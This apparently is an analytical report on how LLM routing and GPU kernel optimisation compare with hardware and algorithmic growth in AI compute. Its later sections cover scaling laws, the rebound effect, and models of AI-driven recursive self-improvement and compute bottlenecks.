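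At the prices in *LLMRouterBench*, running all 13 models on the training questions, as Avengers-Pro required, cost about $1,590 before grading. RouteLLM needed only GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B, which cost about $307. At GPT-5's accuracy or better, Avengers-Pro saved about 1.07 cents per request and RouteLLM about 0.38 cents. Avengers-Pro would therefore recover its label costs after about 150,000 requests and RouteLLM after about 80,000. Avengers-Pro's net savings would exceed RouteLLM's only after about 190,000 requests.

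If 40% of the labels were enough, in line with Lai and colleagues' own tests, Avengers-Pro would break even after about 60,000 requests. Even then, a company with 1,000 requests a day would need about two months to get there.

### The router in ChatGPT

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before answering. Many users complained, partly because OpenAI had removed older models they liked, such as GPT-4o. The router also failed for part of the launch day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and let people choose between automatic, fast and reasoning modes. In December 2025, it stopped routing by default for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, who then got the fast model unless they asked for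 reasoning.

OpenAI has not published how much compute this router saved, and it may have increased the compute used for some users. Altman said shortly after the launch that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. If most people would otherwise have stayed with the fast model, a router that sends hard questions to the reasoning model improves the answers but uses more compute.

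### Savings reported from production

The most detailed production figures come from a vendor. *51% Cost Savings Reported From a Live Production Deployment*, by Lo, an engineer at LiteLLM, describes a LiteLLM customer with more than 450 users. Between April and August 2026, the customer's routers handled about 273,000 requests for $11,736. Lo calculates that sending them all to the most expensive model in each family would have cost $23,985, so the saving was 51%. The monthly saving rose from 43% in May to 61% in early August as the customer adjusted which prompts went to which model.

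Lo does not measure answer quality. He writes that 95% of requests "did not need the biggest model", but his evidence is only that the router sent them elsewhere. If a user gets a bad answer and asks again, his method counts a saving on both requests. The saving could have risen because routing improved or only because the router used cheap models more often. The routers were also the rule-based ones that did not convincingly beat random assignment in LiteLLM's own benchmark.

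The choice of baseline also makes the saving look large. The customer's Claude router saved 47% compared with sending everything to Claude Opus 5. At the prices Lo lists, and assuming the same number of tokens, sending everything to Claude Sonnet 5 would have saved 40% without a router, and sending everything to Claude Haiku 4.5 would have saved 80%. Routing cost $8,997, compared with about $10,200 for Sonnet alone and $3,400 for Haiku alone. Without knowing how good the answers were, the customer can't tell which of the three was the best value.

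That assumption about tokens is uncertain too. Lo thinks it makes 51% a conservative estimate, because the most expensive models usually write more. But in LiteLLM's benchmark, the middle Gemini model, which is cheaper than the flagship, wrote 1.7 times as many reasoning tokens.

LiteLLM also ran a test that measured results as well as cost, which makes it a more useful comparison than the production figure. Its router and Claude Opus 5 alone each solved 16 of 21 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work. The router cost $14.34 and Opus $19.74, a saving of 27%, or 1.38× as many solved tasks per dollar. But with only 21 tasks, a score of 16 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to 89%, so the router could be noticeably worse than Opus despite their equal scores.

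## How do these gains compare with adding hardware?

At current growth rates, even a large gain from kernel optimisation or routing equals only a few months of hardware growth. The same gain matters much more to a developer that can't get more chips, money or power.

### How fast hardware and algorithms improve

Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4–6×), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

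The machines have grown more slowly. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the peak performance of leading systems rose 2.5× a year between 2019 and early 2025. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both rose about 1.6× a year. Companies' systems grew faster, at 3.0× a year, measured using each chip's fastest number format. The longest training runs also became 1.4× as long each year. Multiplying 3.0 by 1.4 gives 4.2× a year, which matches an earlier estimate of growth in training compute. Some of that growth therefore came from longer runs, which developers can't keep extending for many more years.

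One of the most useful estimates of algorithmic progress comes from prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracks the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, it estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3× a year.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | 90% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
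| Compute in frontier training runs | 5× | since 2020 | 4–6× | Epoch AI |
| Peak speed of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5× | 2019–2025 | 2.4–2.7× | Pilz and colleagues |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 | not given | Epoch AI |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 | not given | Epoch AI |
| Supercomputer performance per watt | 1.34× | 2019–2025 | 1.25–1.43× | Pilz and colleagues |
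| Algorithmic efficiency in inference | 3.2× | 2024–2025 | 1.5–6.8× | Gundlach and colleagues |

Chip sales grew about 6× in 2023, so growth of 2.5× is already a slowdown. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but the trend isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

The algorithmic figure is the least certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates: 3× a year from Gundlach and colleagues, a guess of 4× from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a halving of the required training compute every eight months, which is 2.8× a year. The first measures the fall in the price of running models and the last measures the fall in the FLOP needed to train them, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16–60×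 a year for 2023–2025. That estimate is based on the models that reached a given level of ability with the least training compute so far, and it includes gains from post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on text. Some of those models may also have learned from larger models' outputs, which would make their own training look very efficient. Tadepalli pools four estimates and gives inference prices half the weight.

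Most past algorithmic progress may have come from very few ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 352× of its 3,360× total to the move from the LSTM to the Transformer. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, contributed another 3.7×. Together they account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and everything else the paper counts contributes only 2.6×. Both ideas help more in larger training runs. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny run by today's standards, the total algorithmic gain might be only 20×, less than the 32× expected from a decade of Moore's law. Developers therefore needed more hardware to get most of the benefit from better algorithms.

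Kernel gains come on top of the 3,360×, since *On the Origin* counts only FLOP.

### Converting gains into months

A one-off gain can be expressed as the time that hardware growth would need to deliver the same improvement:

months = 12 × log(gain) ÷ log(yearly growth)

If a developer raises utilisation from 35% to 60%, its training runs become 60 ÷ 35 = 1.71 times as fast. If compute grows 5× a year, that speedup is equivalent to 12 × log(1.71) ÷ log(5) = 4.0 months of growth. Across Epoch AI's confidence interval of 4–6× a year, the equivalent ranges from 3.6 to 4.7 months.

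AlphaEvolve's kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%, a gain of 1 ÷ 0.99 = 1.0101×. The same formula in days gives 365 × log(1.0101) ÷ log(5) = 2.3 days.

Routing frees chips only for inference, so a better yardstick is growth in the computing power of new chips, which is 2.5× a year. A router that halves the compute per answer is equivalent to 12 × log(2) ÷ log(2.5) = 9.1 months of that growth. This estimate is on the high side for a service that must maintain quality. In *LLMRouterBench*, the largest cost saving at GPT-5's accuracy was 1.46×, equivalent to 5.0 months if compute fell as much as cost.

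| Gain | At 5× a year | At 2.5× | At 1.49× | At 1.34× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% less training time | 2.3 days | 4.0 days | 9.2 days | 12.5 days |
| Utilisation from 35% to 60% | 4.0 months | 7.1 months | 16 months | 22 months |
| Routing, 1.46× | does not apply | 5.0 months | 11 months | 16 months |
| Routing, 2× | does not apply | 9.1 months | 21 months | 28 months |

The last two columns use the growth in performance per dollar and per watt. They apply to a developer with a fixed chip budget or power supply, whose compute grows only as fast as chips improve.

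### A one-off gain against continuing growth

Utilisation gains can't repeat every year as hardware growth does, because utilisation can't exceed 100%. To match a single year of 5× hardware growth this way, a developer would have to raise utilisation from 20% to 100%, leaving no room for further gains the next year. Routing has a similar limit, because requests that need the strong model must still go to it.

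*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, includes ceilings of this kind for both hardware and software. As efficiency rises, its growth rate shrinks to this share of what it would otherwise be:

(log of the maximum − log of the current level) ÷ (log of the maximum − log of the starting level)

If utilisation starts at 40% and can't exceed 75% in practice, the formula gives 0.35 at 60%, meaning the same engineering effort would raise utilisation only about a third as fast as it did at the start. This slowdown is an assumption of the model, not a measurement, but it fits the experience of kernel engineers, who fix the largest sources of waste first.

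Software has an advantage too, which *GATE* builds into its central equation. Better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware improves only new purchases:

yearly change in effective compute = growth in software efficiency × existing effective compute − depreciation × existing effective compute + new investment × hardware efficiency × software efficiency

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute. During the year it loses 30 to depreciation, based on the 30% annual rate that *GATE* cites, and buys 180, so it ends with 250. If chip makers had offered 20% more performance per dollar, the same spending would have bought 216 units, and the company would have ended with 286, or 14% more. A 20% software gain would have raised all 250 units to the equivalent of 300.

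The difference is small because the company is growing so fast that most of its chips are new. If it bought only 60 units and ended with 130, the software gain would still be 20%, but the better chips would add only 9%. If it bought none, they would add nothing.

The equation fits routing better than kernels. A router reduces computation on whatever chips a service uses, but many kernels run well on only one GPU generation, so a developer with both H100s and B200s may need two versions of a kernel to get the gain on both.

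### Engineers or capital

On a large cluster, even a small software gain costs less than the equivalent hardware. In March 2025, xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips, needed about 300 MW and had an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion, according to Pilz and colleagues. A 1% speed-up there would match adding about 2,000 chips, which would cost $70 million and need 3 MW. Raising utilisation from 35% to 60% would match adding 143,000 chips, which would cost $5 billion and need 214 MW.

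METR estimates that optimising inference takes five engineer-years per model architecture. Even at $1 million per engineer-year, that would cost $5 million, far less than the price of 2,000 chips. Optimisation is also quicker, since an expert can optimise a kernel in weeks, whereas Epoch AI reports that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

But a developer can't simply move its hardware budget to kernel optimisation. Few people can do the work, and after the first few improvements each additional engineer finds less to improve. More chips also speed up any model the developer wants to run, including models not yet designed.

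In *GATE*, the cost of expanding the world's compute rises more than quadratically with the rate of investment, because new chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years to start production and depend on specialised equipment. This mainly affects the industry as a whole, which can't double its orders and expect the same price. A small buyer pays roughly the same for the tenth chip as for the first.

### When power, memory or chips run short

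If the trends up to 2025 continue, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will need 9 GW, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Pilz and colleagues think the industry can probably supply the chips and the money, but expect power to be the main constraint.

Growth at the largest sites hadn't slowed by September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site's power capacity has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, slightly faster than the yearly doubling that Pilz and colleagues found. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

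If power became the limit, software gains would be worth several times as many months of hardware growth. A developer with a fixed power supply can increase its physical compute only by replacing old chips with more efficient ones, which gives about 1.34× a year. At that rate, the utilisation gain that was worth four months of growth at 5× a year would be worth 22 months. Kernel optimisation would deliver somewhat less than this, because a chip that spends less time idle uses more electricity. Routing doesn't have that problem, since it reduces the amount of work.

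Memory bandwidth per chip improves even more slowly than performance per watt, taking at least 3.32 years to double. A number format that halves the bytes moved per token is therefore worth more than three years of hardware improvement. If memory makers couldn't keep up with demand, chip makers would have to build fewer chips, which would make every installed chip more valuable.

The supply of chips could also slow the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI, as of November 2026. Their compute has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it, which can't continue indefinitely. Global spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI expects that the top developers' growth may eventually follow total chip production more closely. If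 growth in training compute fell from 5× to 2.5× a year, the utilisation gain would equal seven months of that growth instead of four.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. If so, a company that frees chips through better kernels or routing can sell the capacity immediately.

### Do kernel and routing gains multiply?

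On paper they do, just as hardware and algorithmic gains multiply in the measure of effective compute that Hernandez and Brown used.

Multiplying the gains from separate improvements can greatly overestimate their combined effect. *On the Origin* tested several improvements to training one at a time and then together. Multiplying the separate results predicted a gain of 21.7×, but the combination gave only 7.9×. The improvements included a new optimiser and a different way of encoding word order, so the result doesn't carry over directly to kernels and routers.

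Kernels and routing interact mainly because each model needs its own kernels. In the earlier example, a strong model uses five units of compute per request, a weak model uses one, and the router sends 70% of requests to the weak model. Suppose better kernels can make either model 1.25× as fast. The table shows the total saving compared with the original service, which sends every request to the strong model.

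| Model with better kernels | Without the router | With the router | Product of the separate gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1× | 2.27× | 2.27× |
| Strong model only | 1.25× | 2.63× | 2.84× |
| Cheap model only | 1× | 2.43× | 2.27× |
| Both | 1.25× | 2.84× | 2.84× |

The gains from kernels and routing multiply exactly only if the kernels speed up both models equally. If engineers improve only the strong model's kernels, the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains, because the router has already moved most of that model's work to the weak model. If they improve only the weak model's kernels, the combined gain is larger than the product, because those kernels save no compute until a router sends requests to that model.

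Routing and kernel optimisation also interact through batch size. In the earlier 4096 × 4096 example, arithmetic limits the speed when a strong model processes 1,024 users at once on an H100, so a kernel with faster arithmetic helps. If a router sends 90% of the users to other models, 102 remain. Loading the parameters and other data then takes about 10.5 microseconds, while the arithmetic takes only 3.5 at full speed, so the faster kernel may save no time. A large service can avoid this by combining the remaining users on fewer copies of the model.

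Routing also reduces the return on kernel work. A 1% gain on a model that runs on 10,000 chips frees about 100 of them. If a router spreads the same traffic over ten models with 1,000 chips each, a 1% gain from a kernel that suits only one model frees about 10. Models from one family may share many kernels, so they may take less work to maintain behind a router than models from several developers.

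The product is therefore best treated as an upper estimate when engineers tuned the kernels for the strong model before the developer added a router. A developer that tunes its kernels for the routed traffic should come closer to that estimate.

### How much of the fall in prices comes from kernels or routing?

The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of about 5–10 a year. Gundlach and colleagues combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a test, so a model with cheap tokens but long answers doesn't look cheaper than it is. They fitted a trend to the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

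On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price fell 5.3× a year, or 4.6× for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers attribute the difference, a factor of 1.15, to shrinking profit margins on other models, because competition should keep the price of running open-weight models close to the cost of the hardware. They then divide 4.6 by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware, which leaves 3.2× a year for what they call algorithmic progress.

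That 3.2× includes gains from better kernels, along with better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. Gundlach and colleagues describe the remainder as a reduction in the operations needed for a task, but better use of the chip would also lower the price, and price data can't be used to separate the two. Over the 19 months of data, 3.2× a year compounds to 6.4×. The data don't show how much faster kernels became, so their share can only be illustrated. If better kernels had made inference 1.25× as fast in that time, they would account for 12% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If they had doubled its speed, they would account for 37%.

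Tracking the price of a single model wouldn't necessarily reveal gains from better kernels. Developers of proprietary models rarely changed a model's token price after its release, and Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data. A company that improves its kernels can keep the saving as profit or pass it on through the price of its next model, where the gain looks like progress in model design.

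The study prices each model separately, so routing between models explains none of the measured fall. A customer who adds a router may save more money.

The 3.2× figure depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues counted all open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond instead of only the best-value ones, they found that prices fell 1.2× a year, less than hardware improvement alone would explain. They think this is because many developers optimise for speed or for abilities that the test doesn't measure.

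The cost of using the best model has meanwhile risen 3–18× a year, because frontier models are larger and reason at greater length. At those rates, rising costs would cancel a 2× saving from routing within three to eight months for a service that always upgrades to the newest model. This trend may also make routing more useful, since a wider cost gap between strong and cheap models increases the saving on every request that doesn't need the strong one.

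### What counts of chips and FLOP miss

Counting chips misses kernel gains, so forecasts depend on the utilisation that forecasters assume. Pilz and colleagues assume 40% utilisation when they estimate how large a supercomputer each training run required. If a run achieved only 20%, it needed a machine twice as large as they estimated.

*GATE* has a different gap, since it includes kernel gains only if the user of the model adds them. Its example of today's compute cost multiplies an H100's speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s by the number of seconds in a year, which assumes the chip is never idle. The studies behind its software term count FLOP, so they don't capture kernel gains either.

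A training-FLOP threshold, such as the EU's 10^25, reflects kernel gains only if the developer uses them for a larger training run. It does not account for better algorithms, or for routing and most other factors that determine how many requests a company can serve.

That omission is becoming more important. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while the 8-bit computing power of its chips had grown only 2.6×. Counting only FLOP would have missed a factor of 1.8. Better serving software and chips with faster memory and connections could each explain part of that factor, so it doesn't measure kernel gains alone.

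Chip counts are still good for comparing developers whose compute differs by a factor of 100, but not by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that better algorithms mattered less than growth in compute over the past decade. Utilisation in large runs has also stayed within a factor of about three, while training compute has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020.

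### Leaders and followers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that cheaper computation helps both developers with little compute and those with a lot. Through an "access effect", more developers can afford to train a model of a given ability. Through a "performance effect", every developer can train a better model for the same money, including those already in the lead.

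Suppose one developer has five times as much training compute as another, and both grow their compute 5× a year. The smaller developer reaches the larger one's current level after 12 months. If better kernels raise both developers' utilisation from 35% to 60%, the smaller one reaches that level in 8 months, but the larger one still has five times as much effective compute. If only the larger developer has the better kernels, its lead grows from 12 months to 16.

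The effect on competition depends on who gets the gain. Most of the industry can use published kernels such as FlashAttention. But large developers can also keep their improvements secret, and Pilz, Heim and Brown expect proprietary advances to widen the gap. A company with more chips has a stronger reason to pay for such work, because each improved kernel saves it more.

Leaders lose their advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a larger budget can no longer improve them much. Routing also depends on such ceilings, because a cheap model can replace a strong one only on requests where the strong one would do little better.

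The argument also applies to dangerous abilities, such as help with designing biological weapons. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect these abilities to appear first in the largest investors' models and to spread as efficiency improves. They want governments to use the time in between to prepare defences. In the example above, a shared kernel gain cuts that time from 12 months to eight for an ability the leader already has.

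## Do these gains make AI more capable, or only cheaper to run?

A saving in compute makes AI more capable only if the developer uses it to build a better model or produce better answers. The three main ways to do that are to do a larger training run, train the model on more problems through reinforcement learning, and give the finished model more time to reason, perhaps with several copies working at once.

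| Use of the saved compute | Do kernels help? | Does routing help? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training run | Yes, by raising utilisation | Only by freeing chips that were serving users |
| More reinforcement learning | Yes, mainly by generating attempts faster | A little, for side tasks such as grading |
| More reasoning or more agents | Yes | Yes, by moving compute from easy requests to hard ones |

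### A larger training run

Scaling laws predict how much a language model improves with more training compute. They usually measure improvement by the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. The best-known law comes from the Chinchilla study of 2022, in which Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes:

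loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the reducible loss. If the developer divides compute optimally between N and D, the reducible loss is proportional to compute^(−αβ/(α + β)).

With Hoffmann and colleagues' values of α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, reducible loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.155. Raising utilisation from 35% to 60% gives 1.7 times as much training compute, which cuts the reducible loss by 8%. Ten times as much compute would cut it by 30%.

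Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published plot and found that the original fitted formula didn't match them. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their own fitting program had stopped too early. With the corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, the two cuts become 9% and 34%.

The corrected formula also gives a sense of scale. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, it predicts a loss of 1.974, of which only 0.157 is reducible:

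| Training compute | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 1.974 | 13.9% |
| 1.7 times as much | 1.960 | 14.1% |
| 10 times as much | 1.921 | 14.6% |
| Unlimited | 1.817 | 16.2% |

Halving the reducible loss would take about 50 times as much compute, far more than higher utilisation can supply. Extrapolating this far is risky with any formula. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula did about as well as a newer one at long range when both were fitted to a full set of training runs, but its error was about six times as large when both were fitted to a restricted set.

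A small change in loss can still matter a lot, because loss measures ability only indirectly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published results and found that performance on a task followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to a test could alter the trend completely. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they learned from the same data, even when their sizes and designs differ. A kernel doesn't change the data, so a developer can expect the extra compute to improve the model overall, but can't predict which tasks will benefit.

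The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, gives a more direct estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that ECI scores rise about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute. At that rate, 1.7 times the compute adds about 3.5 points and 10 times adds 15. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so a 1.7-fold gain from kernels would be worth about a fifth of that difference. This is probably a slight overestimate, because models trained with more compute also tend to be newer and better designed, and the 6.5-point figure may attribute some of the resulting improvement to compute.

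Extra compute can also make better methods worth using. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) divides algorithmic advances into those that help at any scale and those that help only in large models. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs, looked unimportant in 2019 because researchers tested it on models too small to run short of memory. It later became common in large models. Josephson's team combined three advances that help at any scale, including FlashAttention, in a model with 165 million parameters and found a gain equivalent to 3.5 times the compute. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to advances that help only in large models, mainly the Transformer and its derivatives. This split rests partly on a reading of the literature, since the team ran experiments at only one small scale.

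DeepSeek-V3 shows that a developer with few chips can use efficiency gains to train a more capable model. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a less capable version of the H100, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on H100s. Better kernels were only part of the reason, as DeepSeek also used a mixture-of-experts design, a more compact form of attention and lower precision.

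### More reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so the kernels and batching methods that speed up a chatbot also speed up this kind of training. If generation takes 80% of training time and becomes 1.5 times as fast, the whole process becomes 1.36 times as fast by Amdahl's law. A developer that could run 10,000 attempts a day could now run about 13,600.

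A router helps less here, because the attempts normally have to come from the model being trained. It could send some of the grading to a cheaper model, or identify problems that the model being trained already solves every time and would learn little from.

It is unclear how much ability the extra 3,600 attempts would add. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning "remain largely unpublished", and they list post-training compute among the figures they would like developers to release. This route therefore has no equivalent of the Chinchilla calculation, although it may be where faster inference kernels matter most.

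Much of a developer's research compute goes on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Faster kernels let researchers test more ideas on the same chips, and some of those ideas will improve the next model, a benefit that scaling laws don't capture.

### More reasoning and more agents

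A finished model can do better on hard problems if it has more compute for each one. In the Stanford test on software bugs described earlier, the success rate rose by about 5 percentage points on average with each doubling of attempts, so 1.7 times as many attempts would add about 4 points. The gain depends on being able to recognise a correct attempt, which is easy for code that has tests but hard for a legal opinion or a business plan.

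Cunningham and colleagues use estimates from 2023 to compare making a model more capable with running more copies of it. The estimates imply that one ECI point is worth 16–35% more inference compute. Running 1.7 times as many copies would then be worth 1.8–3.5 points, at best the same as using the extra compute for training. But the estimates were made before models that reason at length became common, and they combine two studies with different tasks.

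Routing can make AI more capable if the developer uses the compute it saves on hard requests. In the earlier example, sending 70% of requests to the model that uses less compute saved an average of 2.8 units per request. If the developer puts all of that into the remaining 30%, each hard request gets 14.3 units instead of 5, with no change in total compute. The strong model could then reason for almost three times as long or make almost three times as many attempts. A router alone doesn't widen the range of tasks that AI can do, but the extra compute might, if some hard requests need more reasoning than the service could previously provide.

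### The rebound effect

Cheaper AI may also lead people to use more of it, so a saving on each request need not free any hardware. Economists call this the rebound effect. Its size depends on how strongly demand responds to price:

chips needed afterwards = chips needed before × (efficiency gain)^(ε − 1)

Here ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in use for each 1% fall in price. The formula assumes that the provider passes the whole saving on to customers. Suppose efficiency doubles and the price halves. If ε is 0.5, use rises 1.4-fold and the service needs 29% fewer chips. If ε is 1.5, use rises 2.8-fold and the service needs 41% more chips.

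In training, the rebound seems to be complete. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who writes that efficiency gains "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models", limited only by the company's finances. Amodei is well placed to know, because Anthropic buys a lot of compute, but he gives no figures. Training compute also kept growing while algorithms became more efficient, which fits his claim.

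Researchers' use of AI has also grown quickly. A chart from an OpenAI report, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. In July, OpenAI had reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Neither figure shows how demand responds to price. The researchers don't pay for the AI they use, and Willison suspects that the steep rise from late July came from access to a new model, later released as GPT-6 Astra, rather than from cheaper tokens. If so, the researchers used more AI because it had become more useful.

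The rebound may be weaker among ordinary customers. Developers have rarely cut the price of a proprietary model after its release, so a kernel gain may give customers no reason to use more. Some work, such as sorting a company's existing documents, also has a fixed size. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. For many of those firms, finding a good use for AI may be a bigger obstacle than the price of tokens.

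While chips are scarce, how demand responds to lower prices matters less, because somebody is waiting to use each freed chip. If the freed chips serve customers, AI becomes more widely used, and the revenue may pay for more training later. If researchers get them, the next model may be better.

### Could AI speed up its own development?

AI systems can already write some fast kernels and speed up training code. A faster training run may produce a better AI system, which may then find further improvements. If each round brought a larger gain than the last, progress would accelerate without any new chips.

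Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models this loop from the point where AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. It assumes 30 AI researchers for each human, all thinking 30 times as fast, and a fixed supply of chips. Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that software alone would then compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

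These results depend on how much software can still improve. Forethought estimates 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or between a million and ten million billion times, in two steps:

1. A person's learning over a lifetime takes about 10^24 FLOP. Forethought supposes that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes about 10^28. Matching human learning would therefore save about four orders of magnitude, with a range of two to six.
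2. Human learning is itself far from ideal. People see little data for the size of their brains, much of it has nothing to do with their work, and evolution had to build the brain from slow, local connections. Forethought multiplies guesses for factors like these and arrives at another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.

The authors call this distance a massive uncertainty and say that estimating it involves a fair amount of guesswork. The largest recorded gain they found was about 100-fold, in training a model equal to GPT-2.

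Kernels aren't on Forethought's list of factors, and they couldn't supply a range of this size. Raising a training run's utilisation from 40% to 100% would make it 2.5 times as fast, a gain of 0.4 orders of magnitude. Even if Beam's developer moved all of its arithmetic to 4-bit numbers and reached 100% of the B300's 4-bit peak, which nobody expects, training would be only 29 times as fast, or 1.5 orders of magnitude. Routing can't supply the rest either, because it saves nothing on requests that need the strong model.

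Forethought's model suggests that a loop based on kernels alone would stop accelerating after only a small improvement. The model assumes that returns to research fall steadily to zero as software approaches its limit, and that progress accelerates only while returns are above 1. Forethought's median starting value is 1.2, so acceleration ends after a sixth of the possible doublings. If software can improve by 11 orders of magnitude, acceleration ends after a 68-fold improvement. If kernels started with the same returns but could improve only 2.5-fold, acceleration would end after an improvement of about 17%.

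Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a "growth spurt" and also use kernels as their example of a low ceiling. A spurt can also end because AI improves only one part of a process, as in Amdahl's law. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks only the low apples.

The Decoder reports that in a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast, and METR estimates that each further 1% gain took people about 16 hours. METR then gave six AI models a highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. They might have done much better starting from an earlier, less optimised version.

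### The compute bottleneck

Even a loop with plenty of software improvements left to find could run short of compute for testing them. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study, examines this objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. He uses a standard formula from economics, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, also apply to AI research. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

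pace of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is research compute and L is the amount of thinking that people and AI put into research, both relative to today. The parameter ρ describes how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ approaches zero as L grows, and the pace can't exceed (½)^(1/ρ) × K. With today's compute, the limits are:

| ρ | Fastest possible progress, relative to today |
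|---|---|
| −1 | 2× |
| −0.4 | 6× |
| −0.2 | 32× |
| −0.1 | 1,024× |
| 0 | no limit |

At ρ = −0.2, a thousand times as much thinking makes progress only about 10 times as fast, and an unlimited amount makes it about 30 times as fast. Estimates of ρ from other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15.

Davidson argues that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 in AI research, because the economic estimates are based on adding workers, while AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. They could learn more from small experiments, or stop unpromising ones early. He concludes that a shortage of compute is unlikely to stop an acceleration in its early stages but could well stop it later. A commenter on the post makes a more basic objection to the formula, that it takes today's balance of compute and labour as its starting point. If a single slow researcher had all of today's compute, the formula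 would imply that adding billions of brilliant colleagues could make the work only a few times faster.

Better kernels ease this bottleneck by raising the limit on progress, which is proportional to K. Increasing utilisation from 35% to 60% would raise the limit from 32 to 55 times today's pace. More or better AI researchers can only bring progress closer to that limit.

But that benefit could disappear if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the main training run. Faster kernels speed up the experiments and the main run equally. If the developer uses the gain to enlarge the main run, each useful experiment has to grow too, and the number it can run stays the same.

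Whitfill and Wu tested both versions on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated how easily labour replaces compute from how the companies' spending changed as chips became cheaper relative to staff. When they counted all research compute, the two replaced each other easily, which would allow an acceleration. But labour could hardly replace compute when they counted only experiments close to the size of the largest run. They had 27 observations and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. That assumption looks doubtful given the estimate above that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research compute outside final training runs, so these data can't show which version is right.

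### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the loop as a product of three numbers:

return to research × rise in research productivity per ECI point × ECI points per unit of effective compute

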